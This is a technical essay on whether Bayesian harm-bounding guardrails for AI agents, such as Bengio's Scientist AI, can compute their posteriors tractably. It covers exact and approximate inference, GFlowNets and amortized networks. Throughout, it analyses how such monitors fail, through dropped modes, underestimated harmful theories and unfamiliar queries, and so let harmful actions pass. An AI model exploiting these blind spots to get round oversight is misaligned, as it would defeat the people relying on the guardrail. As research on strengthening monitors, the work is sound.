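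Low treewidth may not be enough to make inference tractable for a guardrail that searches for a cautious theory. If each theory assigns a value to every variable, we can take maximums instead of sums during elimination, with the same amount of computation. If theories leave some variables open, we have to sum over those variables before we maximise over theories. This restricts the elimination order, and every permitted order may create huge tables. Kwisthout (2015) gives one case that stays tractable, in which the treewidth is small, the variables have few possible values, and the most probable answer has a high probability. The last condition may not hold for a cautious guardrail, since the theory it needs to find may be improbable.

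### Moderate probabilities and little evidence

If exact inference is too expensive, an approximation may still be cheap. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that this is so for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, whatever their treewidth. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, give the algorithm in full. To estimate the probability of the data and harm together, it works like this:

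1. Fix every observed variable at its observed value, and fix "harm occurs" as well.
2. Draw values for all the other variables by forward sampling.
3. Score the draw. Multiply the probabilities that the tables give to the fixed values, and divide by the largest value this product could have, so that no score exceeds 1.
4. Repeat until the scores add up to a target. For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, the target is about 1,170.
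5. Divide the total by the number of draws and undo the scaling.

A second run without "harm occurs" estimates the probability of the data alone, and dividing the first result by the second gives an estimate of the posterior probability of harm.

The number of draws depends on how much the probabilities in the tables vary. Let k be the number of fixed variables, and let Γ be the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that any fixed variable's table gives to the same value. No score can be below Γ<sup>−k</sup>, so the algorithm needs at most about 1,170 × Γ<sup>k</sup> draws. If every probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then Γ is 1.5. The bound is then about 4 million draws for 20 fixed variables, which is feasible, but about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> for 100.

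The dependence on k comes from the problem, not just from this algorithm. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* lists the combinations of limits that make approximation tractable, and a limit on Γ without one on the amount of evidence is not among them. To see why, suppose the variables of a 100-variable formula are set at random, and 200 sensors report on whether the settings satisfy it. Each sensor provides only weak evidence, reporting "yes" with probability 0.6 if they do and 0.4 if they don't. All 200 report "yes". If the formula has a single solution, the prior odds against having hit it are about 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, but the reports multiply the odds in favour by 1.5<sup>200</sup>, or about 2<sup>117</sup>. So the settings almost certainly satisfy the formula, and a 201st sensor will report "yes" with probability about 0.6. If the formula has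 no solution, that probability is 0.4. Estimating it to within 0.09 would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

An overseer that reads thousands of log entries is in the same position. The hospital folder from the first section already strains the limit. Its three theories give a quiet week probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, so each week contributes a factor of 8, and a year of quiet weeks contributes about 10<sup>47</sup>. (The algorithm often stops well before the limit, and with only three theories nobody would need it.)

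Deterministic rules are worse still, because a single probability of zero in a relevant table makes Γ infinite, and software mostly follows such rules. Replacing the zeros with 0.001 brings Γ down to about 1,000, but three such variables together still contribute a factor of a billion.

Γ concerns the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities, so a rare harm causes no trouble if its probability is about one in a million whatever else happens. Γ becomes large when a harm is nearly impossible in most circumstances but likely in one, which is the kind of harm an overseer exists to catch. For example, if deleting a folder has a 60% chance of harming somebody when it is the only copy and a one-in-a-million chance otherwise, Γ is 600,000.

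I think any guardrail needs a way to detect that its inference hasn't finished, and this algorithm provides one. Pradhan and Dagum tested it on 65 cases from a medical network with 146 variables and an average of 34.5 observations per case. They capped the number of iterations at 50,000 and set a target relative error of at most 5%. The error exceeded 5% in 11% of cases, compared with 79% for the older method of weighting samples by likelihood. In all but one of the failures, the algorithm had completed less than 30% of its recommended number of iterations. A guardrail could treat an unfinished run as a reason to block the action. Pradhan and Dagum could measure these errors only because exact inference also worked on this network, which gave them the right answers.

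The condition is easy to check when the world model has tables to read, but a neural network has none. Some related conditions are hard to check even with tables. Kwisthout describes one based on the total strength of the dependencies given the evidence. Calculating that strength normally requires the posterior probabilities one is trying to estimate.

### Probabilistic circuits

A developer can also structure the world model so that inference takes little compute. A *probabilistic circuit*, of which the sum-product network is the best-known kind, uses additions and multiplications to calculate the probability of any setting of the variables. The branches of a multiplication must involve different variables, and the branches of an addition must involve the same ones.

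The hospital example already has this form, with one addition over three products. The probability of a quiet week followed by harm from the deletion is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0 \;+\; 0.25 \times 0.3 \times 0.02 \;+\; 0.25 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.0165.$$

We sum over a variable by putting 1 in place of its probabilities and running the same calculation. Doing this for harm gives 0.4 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.5, the probability of a quiet week. Dividing the first result by the second gives 0.033, the same average risk as before. Each answer takes one pass through the circuit, so the amount of computation is proportional to the circuit's size, however many variables we sum over.

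Any network of low treewidth has a small circuit, because we can write down the additions and multiplications that variable elimination performs. Circuits can also exploit regularities that treewidth doesn't measure, such as two variables that affect each other only when a third is true.

But some simple distributions have no small circuit. Suppose 60 patients occupy 60 beds, one to a bed, and every arrangement is equally likely. A circuit for this distribution has an input for each pairing of a patient with a bed, and it has to add up one product for every possible arrangement. That sum is the permanent, apart from a constant factor. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that computing the permanent without subtraction takes exponentially many multiplications, and ordinary probabilistic circuits don't subtract. So a hospital bed plan is already too much for a compact exact circuit, and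 institutions are full of rotas, appointment slots and other one-to-one arrangements. (Sampling algorithms can approximate the permanent efficiently if no entry is negative, so the difficulty here lies with circuits and not with inference in general.)

This is the easiest of the structural claims to verify. A program can count the operations and confirm both rules in one pass. Verifying that the circuit describes the world is much harder. Developers might train a small circuit that treats the beds as nearly independent, and it could predict most logs well while still giving some probability to two patients in one bed. Its answers would be exact for its own model, but that model would not match the real hospital.

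Even when a circuit makes averages easy to compute, its most probable setting can be hard to find. Conaty, Maua and de Campos show in *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* that finding this setting is NP-hard even for tree-shaped circuits of height two. At height three, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 2<sup>f(n)</sup> of the highest probability, for any function f that grows more slowly than the circuit's size n. If each theory is a setting of the circuit's variables, a circuit helps a guardrail that averages harm across theories but may not help one that searches for the worst plausible theory.

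### Posteriors with a single peak

If the unknowns are continuous quantities such as doses or temperatures, the shape of the posterior matters more than the network's graph. The easy case is a *log-concave* posterior, one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere. It has a single peak, as a bell curve does. *Langevin dynamics* samples from it by repeatedly taking a small step uphill on the logarithm of the posterior and adding a little random noise:

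$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla \log P(x_k \mid D) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi_k,$$

where η is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The usual measure of error is the *KL divergence*, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. If the logarithm curves downwards at a rate of at least α everywhere, the KL divergence from the posterior shrinks by a factor of at least e<sup>−2αt</sup> after time t, ignoring the error from taking finite steps. Reducing it from 10 to 0.001 takes a time of about 4.6/α.

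Bruna and Han identify two situations in which sampling should be easy. If the evidence is strong about every combination of the unknowns, the posterior has a single peak. If it is weak about all of them, the posterior is close to the prior, and samples from the prior need only a small correction. They also describe *tilted transport*, a transformation that uses a trained denoising network to turn a posterior into one that is easier to sample. They prove that the new posterior is log-concave under certain conditions, which can hold when the measurements are moderately noisy or moderately precise.

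If the distribution has two separate peaks, the random walk has to cross the improbable region between them, which can take time exponential in the distance. Two rival theories that fit the data equally well generally produce two peaks. So the condition tends to fail when the evidence leaves a serious question open, which is when an overseer most needs its posterior to be right.

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) shows that a useful form of approximate posterior sampling can be done in polynomial time even with many peaks. The result assumes that the prior has thin tails and a smoothly varying slope, that the sampler has access to this slope at every noise level, and that the logarithm of the likelihood is smooth and concave. The sampler starts by replacing the prior with a plain bell curve, which gives a log-concave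 target when combined with the likelihood. It then brings in the real prior gradually, first heavily blurred with noise and then less blurred, and follows the changing posterior with Langevin steps.

The distribution of the resulting samples is guaranteed to be close in KL divergence to the posterior that a slightly blurred prior would give. It is also guaranteed to be close to the true posterior, but only in *Fisher divergence*, which compares the slopes of the logarithms of two distributions. This means the samples near any one peak are distributed about correctly. But closeness in Fisher divergence barely constrains how much probability each peak has, because multiplying a whole peak by a constant doesn't change the slope of its logarithm.

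We can put numbers into a formula that Parulekar and colleagues give for an example with two peaks. If the prior's peaks are 20 units apart in each of two directions and the measurement's noise variance is 31, the true posterior gives the second peak a probability of about 4 in a million. A distribution that splits its probability evenly between the peaks overstates the second peak's probability by a factor of more than 100,000, yet the Fisher divergence between the two distributions is at most about 10<sup>−11</sup>. The opposite error, which gives almost no probability to a peak that should have half, can be just as hard to detect. If that peak is the theory that predicts harm, the guardrail allows the action.

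The guarantee about the blurred prior does control the probabilities of the peaks, but its usefulness depends on what the blurring hides. In the one-way function problem from the previous section, enough blurring makes every secret string equally likely again, so a sampler can meet the guarantee without learning anything about the secret. The method is also slower than "polynomial" suggests. When one slows the second stage by a factor of κ, the bound on Fisher divergence falls in proportion to κ<sup>−3/32</sup>, so cutting the bound to a tenth means slowing that stage by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The bound is an upper limit from a proof, and the method may do much better in practice.

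Medical imaging comes reasonably close to these assumptions, but questions such as who wrote an email or what a contract requires have discrete answers with no useful slope between them. Where a model does use continuous unknowns, developers can start several runs from very different points. If the runs settle in different places, the sampler has not mixed, but even runs that agree may all have missed the same peak.

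### Partial theories and narrow domains

Perhaps the overseer doesn't need a theory that explains all the data, which would generally be too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues would like harm bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, and they list this among their open problems. Such bounds might also avoid the assumption that one of the candidate theories is correct about the whole world.

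In a Bayesian network, we can delete any variable that has no influence, direct or indirect, on the evidence or on harm, and the answer stays exactly the same. For example, we can leave out the colour of the server room's door. But when the evidence is a hospital's logs, nearly everything that staff and software do influences it.

Leaving out a variable that does matter is a different thing. We could sum over its possible values, but that is the computation we hoped to avoid. Or we could assume whatever value makes harm most likely. That is safe, though with many omitted variables the bound will often be close to 1. The remaining option is to leave the variable out and accept a weaker claim:

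$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm through a modelled cause}) + P(\text{harm through any other cause}).$$

The partial theory can bound only the first term. If that bound is 0.5% and other causes could add 2%, the bound on the total risk is 2.5%. The 2% has to come from evidence outside the model, and past records are sometimes enough. If 3,000 comparable deletions caused no harm of any unmodelled kind, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such harm is below 0.1%. This assumes that future deletions resemble past ones, which is doubtful when an agent chooses them.

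An omitted cause can also make the first term badly wrong. In the hospital example, four quiet weeks brought the average probability of harm down to 0.03%. Suppose the ward was closed for building work the whole time, and none of the three theories includes closures. Nobody opens the folder in a closed ward, whatever it contains, so the quiet weeks are no evidence at all. The posterior should have stayed equal to the prior, giving an average of 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 15.5%, so the overseer's estimate is about 500 times too low. Somebody listing the causes of harm might easily leave out the closure, because it harms nobody by itself.

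Delgrange (2026) gives a similar example in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. A delivery robot trains mainly in one corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training included none of the forklift traffic there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep estimating how reliable the model is in each region and mark routes like this one as uncertified, but this is a research agenda and not yet a tested system. Delgrange also notes that existing methods for building provably correct controllers need an explicit, finite model, which makes them impractical in open-ended settings.

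This approach can work well in a narrow domain. A guardrail for an infusion pump might take as inputs the drug, the dose, the patient's weight, a few test results and the state of the pump. Engineers can list the causes of an overdose, test the list against years of incident reports and run variable elimination in milliseconds. I'd trust a harm bound from such a model much more than one from a general model with an approximate posterior.

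Combining many narrow models into a general overseer is harder. The risks add up, so if 200 models each allow a 0.1% chance of their own kind of harm, together they allow up to a 20% chance of some harm. Somebody also has to decide which models apply to a proposed action. An agent that writes software, sends emails and negotiates with suppliers will keep proposing actions that no model covers. The overseer can block those actions or send them to a person, but they could make up most of a general-purpose agent's work.

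## Test a claim that a trained network makes inference tractable

A developer who can't restrict an overseer's theories to a tractable family can try *amortized inference* instead, which means training a neural network once to output approximate posteriors quickly for many later queries. Bengio and colleagues rely on this method more than on any other and plan to use it for both parts of their Scientist AI, the world model and the inference machine.

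Bengio and Hu's *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* compares a trained network to a scientist who spends two decades in school and then answers hard questions in her field quickly. Without amortization, she would skip school and work out every answer from scratch. Amortization can save a lot of computation. If a search takes an hour per query, and training takes as much computation as 100,000 hours of searching, training saves computation overall after about 100,000 queries, which a busy guardrail could receive in a day.

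Developers can train the inference network without collecting real examples. A program that knows only the rules of Go can learn by playing against itself as many times as its computing budget allows, and Bengio and Hu want the world model to fill the role of those rules by generating practice questions. The world model should stay compact because limited data can support only so much detail. The inference network can be very large because it has an unlimited supply of practice questions, which makes overfitting unlikely.

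### Errors that cost little in training

The KL divergence can again measure how far the network's distribution q is from the posterior p, but its value depends on which distribution comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_T q(T)\log\frac{q(T)}{p(T)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_T p(T)\log\frac{p(T)}{q(T)}.$$

*Variational inference* turns inference into a search for the q closest to the posterior. It usually minimises KL(q ‖ p), the *reverse* divergence, because of this identity:

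$$\log P(D) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim q}\big[\log P(T)P(D\mid T)-\log q(T)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the expectation lowers the divergence by the same amount. We can estimate the expectation without the normalising constant by drawing theories from the network and computing their weights.

The reverse divergence, unlike the forward one, can stay small when a network drops modes. After one quiet week in the hospital example, the duplicate, billing and only-copy theories had posteriors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If a network gives the only-copy theory zero probability and scales up the other two in proportion, the reverse divergence is only 0.05, but the average probability of harm falls from 3.3% to 0.3%. In general, dropping theories with a combined posterior of m gives a reverse divergence of −ln(1 − m), which is only 0.69 when m is one half. Training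 is also unlikely to restore the missing theory, because it draws theories from q, which no longer produces that one.

KL(p ‖ q), the *forward* divergence, is infinite if the network gives zero probability to a theory that the posterior allows. Minimising it requires samples from the posterior, which we don't have for real logs. But we can get them for simulated logs. If we draw a theory from the prior and use it to simulate a log, that theory is an exact sample from the posterior given that log. A network that learns to guess the theory behind each simulated log therefore minimises the forward divergence, averaged over simulated logs.

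Developers can train a network to imitate Bayesian prediction in much the same way. They simulate a log, hide the last entry, and score the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that entry. The Bayesian prediction gets the best possible average score. It averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each theory by its posterior given the rest of the log.

Both methods optimise an average over simulated logs, so they are unreliable on logs the simulator rarely produces. Suppose one simulated log in a million comes from a hospital where somebody is tampering with the records. Even if the network handles those logs so badly that the divergence on each is 5, the average rises by only 0.000005. If the overseer later works somewhere with frequent tampering, it will encounter this error often.

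### How a GFlowNet builds a theory

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds a theory in small steps. Training adjusts the steps until the chance of ending with each theory is proportional to its weight. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to causal graphs, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its nightly backup slows the network, and whether a slow network delays lab results. Each effect is an arrow that may or may not be in the causal graph, so there are four possible graphs. Each graph's weight below is its prior times its likelihood, multiplied by a common constant to make the weights whole numbers.

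| Arrows in the graph | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/12 |
| Backup → slow network | 3 | 3/12 |
| Slow network → late results | 2 | 2/12 |
| Both | 6 | 6/12 |

The GFlowNet draws a graph like this:

1. It starts with no arrows.
2. The neural network gives a probability to every legal move, which is either adding a missing arrow or stopping. (In larger problems, a filter removes moves that would create a loop.)
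3. The program picks a move at random with those probabilities.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it picks "stop". The graph at that point is the sample.

It can build the graph with both arrows in two orders, and a graph with k arrows in k! orders. To get the probability of a graph, we would have to add up the probabilities of all its orders. Training avoids this sum by using a *backward policy*, a rule for taking the graph apart. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) uses the simplest rule, which removes an arrow uniformly at random at each step, so every order has a backward probability of 1/k!.

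Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed the loss that many later papers use. For a sequence of moves τ that ends in graph G, it is

$$L(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{w(G)\,P_B(\tau\mid G)}\right)^2.$$

Here P<sub>F</sub>(τ) is the product of the probabilities the network gave to its moves, w(G) is the graph's weight, P<sub>B</sub> is the backward probability, and Z is an extra number trained along with the network.

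Suppose Z is already 12 and an untrained network gives equal probability to all legal moves. It adds the backup arrow with probability 1/3, then the other arrow with probability 1/2, and then has to stop. The top of the fraction is 12 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2 and the bottom is 6 × 1/2 = 3, so the loss is (ln(2/3))<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.16. Training then makes this sequence slightly more probable.

In this example, the loss is zero for every sequence when the network makes these choices:

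| Current graph | Stop | Add the backup arrow | Add the late-results arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1/12 | 6/12 | 5/12 |
| Backup arrow only | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| Late-results arrow only | 2/5 | 3/5 | – |

The chance of ending with both arrows is then 6/12 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 3/5 = 1/2, which is the correct value. Whitammer and colleagues prove that zero loss gives the correct chances in general. Zero loss means that Z × P<sub>F</sub>(τ) = w(G) × P<sub>B</sub>(τ | G) for every sequence. If we add this up over all the orders that build G, the backward probabilities sum to one, so the chance of ending with G is w(G)/Z. These chances also sum to one, so Z must be the total weight of all the graphs, which is the normalising constant. Computing it is #P-complete in general, so training must take a lot of computation for some collections of theories.

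Zero loss on the network's own samples doesn't show that it has learned the posterior. Suppose that early in training the network almost stops adding the backup arrow. It can then settle at Z = 3, stopping immediately with probability 1/3 and otherwise adding the late-results arrow and stopping. The loss is zero for both sequences, so training on them no longer changes the network. But the graphs with a backup arrow, which never appear in the samples, have three quarters of the posterior probability.

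*On-policy* training uses the network's own samples. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves that on-policy trajectory balance adjusts the network's moves, on average, in the same direction as minimising a reverse KL divergence, so it also tends to drop modes. *Off-policy* training uses sequences generated in another way, for example by mixing random moves with the network's own. Suppose a random move adds the backup arrow, which the stuck network would add with probability 0.001, and the network then stops, which it does with probability 1/2. The loss for that sequence is about 58, and training starts to raise the arrow's probability.

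### Experiments with exact answers

Researchers can measure the full error of a learned posterior when they can list all the theories. A program can score every loop-free causal graph on five variables, because there are only 29,281. Ten variables give about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> graphs, which is too many to score. Deleu and colleagues tested their GFlowNet on 20 random five-variable problems with 100 observations each. Its probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones.

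Whitammer and colleagues used the same kind of problem to compare training methods. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and exact posteriors, which is zero if they are identical and never exceeds one.

| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
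| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

With five variables, off-policy training reduced the error of trajectory balance by a factor of about 500. It made the reverse KL method worse, because that method has to reweight the off-policy samples and the weights add a lot of noise.

Even in the best row, adding a variable multiplied the error by about 25 the first time and 58 the second, while the number of graphs grew by factors of 22 and 54. If the error kept growing as fast as the number of graphs, the method would fail at seven variables. Three sizes are far too few to establish this trend, and a related loss in the same experiment worsened more slowly. Still, developers should check for this pattern before they trust results from small problems.

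Some larger problems also allow a partial check. Deleu and colleagues used a dataset of 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins, from which other researchers had already computed the exact probability of each arrow. They scored each method by how well its probabilities separated the arrows in a published protein graph from other possible arrows. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and a standard random-walk sampler 0.665. On a smaller set of 853 measurements, the random walk found a group of equivalent graphs that scored higher than any the GFlowNet sampled.

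At 20 variables, the GFlowNet was competitive with other approximate methods. At 50, its results varied more, partly because the network underfitted. Training also became harder as the dataset grew, because more data gives the posterior sharper peaks, and adding one arrow can then change a graph's weight enormously. This is a problem for an overseer, which should become safer as it reads more logs.

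*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to learn the strength and form of each causal effect as well as the arrows. On five variables, the correlation between the estimated and exact arrow probabilities was 0.998, compared with 0.82 for the best competing method. On 61 genes, the GFlowNet predicted unseen data much better than random-walk samplers.

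They had no exact answers for larger problems, so they compared the probability the network gave to each theory it sampled with that theory's weight. The match was good for 20-variable problems, which they took as evidence of accuracy "at least around the modes it captures". Because the test used only the network's own samples, it couldn't show whether the network missed other probable theories. On protein data, the match was good with 100 measurements but much worse with all 4,200, where the network seemed to underestimate the probabilities of the theories it sampled.

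### Posteriors over text

An overseer of general-purpose agents would need theories written in something closer to ordinary language. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats a chain of reasoning as the unknown that links a question to its answer. It weights each chain by the probability that a language model gives to the question, chain and answer together. The model can easily compute this probability for any particular chain, but sampling chains in proportion to it is intractable.

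They first asked a model with six billion parameters for random whole numbers up to 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001, while a standard reinforcement learning method left the answers badly skewed. The right distribution is known in this case, so the result directly tests the training method.

In the arithmetic test, the model had to plan a calculation using a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. It was trained on sums of three or four numbers. The GFlowNet version got 95% of new three-number problems right, 75% of four-number problems and 41% of five-number problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples scored 72%, 20% and 13%. So matching a distribution helped the model generalise, but its accuracy fell by nearly half between four-number problems, the longest in training, and five-number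 problems.

These scores measure how often the answers are right rather than how closely the method approximates the posterior, which nobody could compute. Hu and colleagues also point out that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge. If the language model assigns too little probability to a dangerous explanation, even a perfect sampler will reproduce that mistake.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

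The experiments above are three to four years old. Later work has improved the training and the theory, but researchers still test on posteriors of similar size. *gfnx* (2025), a fast software library for GFlowNets, includes a causal-graph benchmark with 100 observations per problem and exact posteriors for comparison. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses graphs with 5, 10 and 15 variables. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* uses the protein data again.

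Fifteen variables already allow about 2.4 × 10<sup>41</sup> graphs, but a theory about a hospital, its staff and its software would need far more than 15 variables. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on short, domain-specific theories, with networks much smaller than frontier AI systems. They wrote that it "remains to be shown how these methods can be scaled further".

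One way to handle larger graphs is to simplify the posterior. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) trains a network that takes the whole history of experiments as input and outputs a separate probability for each arrow. It treats the arrows as independent and leaves a joint distribution to future work. Suppose, for example, the data show that either the backup slows the network or the slow network triggers the backup, with equal probability. Independent arrows would each have probability 1/2, so half of the total probability would go to graphs with neither arrow or both, which the data exclude.

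Choosing what to train the network on remains difficult. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that adding random moves can waste samples on regions the network has already learned, while the network misrepresents other high-probability regions.

### Why no network of practical size can answer everything

Would the hardness results still matter if developers had unlimited time and compute for training, and so could find the best possible network of a given size?

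The hardness results would still hold for a trained network, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Once training ends, a network is a fixed circuit. The class *P/poly* contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length and no limit on the work needed to find it. Suppose that for every input length some polynomial-size network could estimate any posterior probability to within 0.49. We could then solve any satisfiability problem one variable at a time, as in Dagum and Luby's hardness result, and all of NP would lie inside P/poly, which the stronger assumption rules out.

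Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the *polynomial hierarchy* would then collapse. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the problem statement. "Is there a rota that covers every shift?" is an NP question, because anyone can quickly check a proposed rota. "For every possible set of absences, is there a rota that covers the shifts?" is one level up. Theorists believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below.

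If NP had small circuits, we could replace the question about absences with "Is there a small circuit that, for every set of absences, produces a working rota?" The answer is the same, but now "there is" comes before "for every". Repeating this swap would reduce a question with any fixed number of alternations to one with two levels. Almost no complexity theorist expects this, though nobody has ruled it out.

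A large enough network could memorise the answer to every possible input, but the table of answers quickly becomes too big as inputs get longer. A trillion entries cover every input of about 40 bits, which is five characters of text.

The hardness argument also applies to an overseer with only one world model, fixed before training begins. In the hardness proofs, each formula gets its own network of variables, but we can use a single network and supply the formula as evidence. The network has n fair coins, one for each variable in the formula, and a switch for every possible three-variable clause. A clause counts as satisfied if its switch is off or the coins satisfy it. A final variable V is true when every clause counts as satisfied. This world model is the same for every formula with n variables. To pose a particular formula, we tell the overseer which switches are on and that V is true.

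With three coins there are eight possible clauses, each with its own switch. Turning on only the three clauses in the earlier formula gives the same posterior as before, in which a is true with probability 0.6. With 100 coins there are about 1.3 million switches, which is a plausible number of facts for a system that reads logs.

The same problem can arise from ordinary documents instead of switches. A general world model has to interpret an email that lists which nurses can't work together and who is away on which nights. If another email says that the manager found a rota satisfying all these rules, computing the probability that a particular nurse works on Friday is a problem of this kind. A trained network may do well on the rules that real wards have, but no network of feasible size does well on every list of rules somebody could write (assuming NP is not contained in P/poly).

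Amortization therefore moves computation into training and makes the network accurate on the distribution of queries that training covered. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the network reason for longer when a query is unfamiliar. That could help, but it moves some of the computation back to run time, and the guardrail first has to detect that the query is unfamiliar.

### More compute without more data

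The defenders' best reply is that an overseer doesn't need to answer every question. Bengio argues that developers can keep improving the approximation by training a larger network for longer, without collecting more observations. He expects networks to be much more efficient than random-walk samplers because networks can exploit regularities and generalise across an exponential number of theories. In the Scientist AI proposal, he and his colleagues conclude that only computation limits scaling.

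They are right that data aren't the limit, at least when the weights are easy to compute. The data and the prior determine the posterior, and a developer can test the network on as many imagined theories as the budget allows. The Go analogy also has some merit, since exact play is intractable and networks still became superhuman by playing against themselves. But a network can win at Go just by finding better moves than its opponent, while a harm bound requires that no important theory is missing.

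The claim is weaker when the weights are hard to compute. In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, a program could calculate each theory's weight directly. When a theory leaves many variables open, calculating its weight requires another intractable sum, which Bengio and colleagues would estimate with the inference network. They note that the network would tend to underestimate the likelihoods of theories that take a lot of computation to reason with, and so be biased towards approximations that take less. They see this as useful, just as it is useful for chemists to work with chemical theories instead of solving the equations of quantum physics.

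Errors in the network's likelihood estimates are dangerous for a guardrail. Suppose an intruder running unusual software caused some strange log entries, and the network underestimates this theory's likelihood by a factor of 1,000. The theory may then drop out of the credible set. The trajectory balance loss could still be zero everywhere, because the network would be matching the wrong weights perfectly.

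Convergence with unlimited compute also doesn't imply that a network will converge quickly. For example, if a network has to recover a secret string s from f(s), where f is a one-way function, ten or a thousand times more training would make no noticeable difference, because no feasible amount is enough. Other problems have regularities that a network can find in an afternoon. Developers can't tell from smooth improvement on easy queries which kind of problem the remaining errors come from.

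Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, give the clearest account so far of what the rate depends on. For trajectory balance, their theorem implies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\le\;2\sqrt{2\,C\,L},$$

where L is half the average trajectory balance loss during training. C measures coverage. It is large if training rarely samples the sequences on which the network and the posterior disagree, and infinite if it never samples some of them. In the example where the network never added the backup arrow, L was zero and C was infinite, so the theorem gave no assurance. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) also finds that the number of samples needed grows with the distance between the training distribution and the target.

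If coverage is uniformly good and some smoothness conditions hold, Hu and colleagues show that after T training steps the expected divergence is at most a constant times

$$\bar\epsilon + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term, the floor, measures errors that no small adjustment to the network's parameters can reduce, so longer training doesn't remove them. The floor is zero if the network is a table with a separate entry for every possible move, but such a table would be exponentially large.

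If a guardrail relies on the network not underestimating a theory with posterior probability p by a factor of 1,000, the sum of the two divergences has to be below about 7p to guarantee this. That limit is 0.35 for a theory with a posterior of 5%, and 0.0035 for one with a posterior of 0.05%. Even with no floor, the square-root rate means that the second target takes 10,000 times as many steps as the first. For the credible-set cutoff that went with a 100-bit theory, about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, it takes more than 10<sup>60</sup> times as many steps as the first. These step counts come from an upper limit, and real training may converge much faster, but a safety claim would need evidence that it does.

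A developer who relies on more compute should therefore be able to supply several measurements:

- how the error falls as training compute grows, on problems with exact answers;
- how that curve changes as the number of theories and the amount of data increase;
- where the curve levels off for a network of the size they plan to deploy;
- how large the error is on improbable theories that predict harm, and on the queries that agents will actually send.

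Researchers can already run part of this test. The protein experiment shows that they can compute exact arrow probabilities for 11 variables, even though they can't list all the graphs. They could train networks of several sizes on problems with 5 to 11 variables and measure whether the compute needed for a fixed accuracy grows slowly or in proportion to the number of graphs. If it grows in proportion, a larger compute budget won't solve the overseer's problem.

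## Measure the approximation error and carry it into the bound

The harm bounds hold for the exact posterior, but any overseer we can build will use an approximate one. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the approximation error among their open problems. Carrying a known error into the bound takes a few lines of algebra, but it is much harder to find out how large the error is.

### Three kinds of error

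In his 2024 essay, Bengio divides the errors of a trained network into three kinds. A *missing mode* is a theory that has substantial posterior probability but is given almost no probability by the network. A *spurious mode* is an implausible theory that the network gives high probability. The third kind is a small inaccuracy in the probability of a theory the network has found.

Small inaccuracies are the easiest to tolerate. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) compares a GFlowNet with an exact distribution over ways of switching off parts of a neural network. The two looked almost identical, though statistical tests found small discrepancies, and the GFlowNet needed about 1% of the computation. Bengio suggests measuring such errors from the training loss and putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities. For example, a trajectory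 balance loss of 0.01 means that the ratio inside its logarithm differs from 1 by about 10%.

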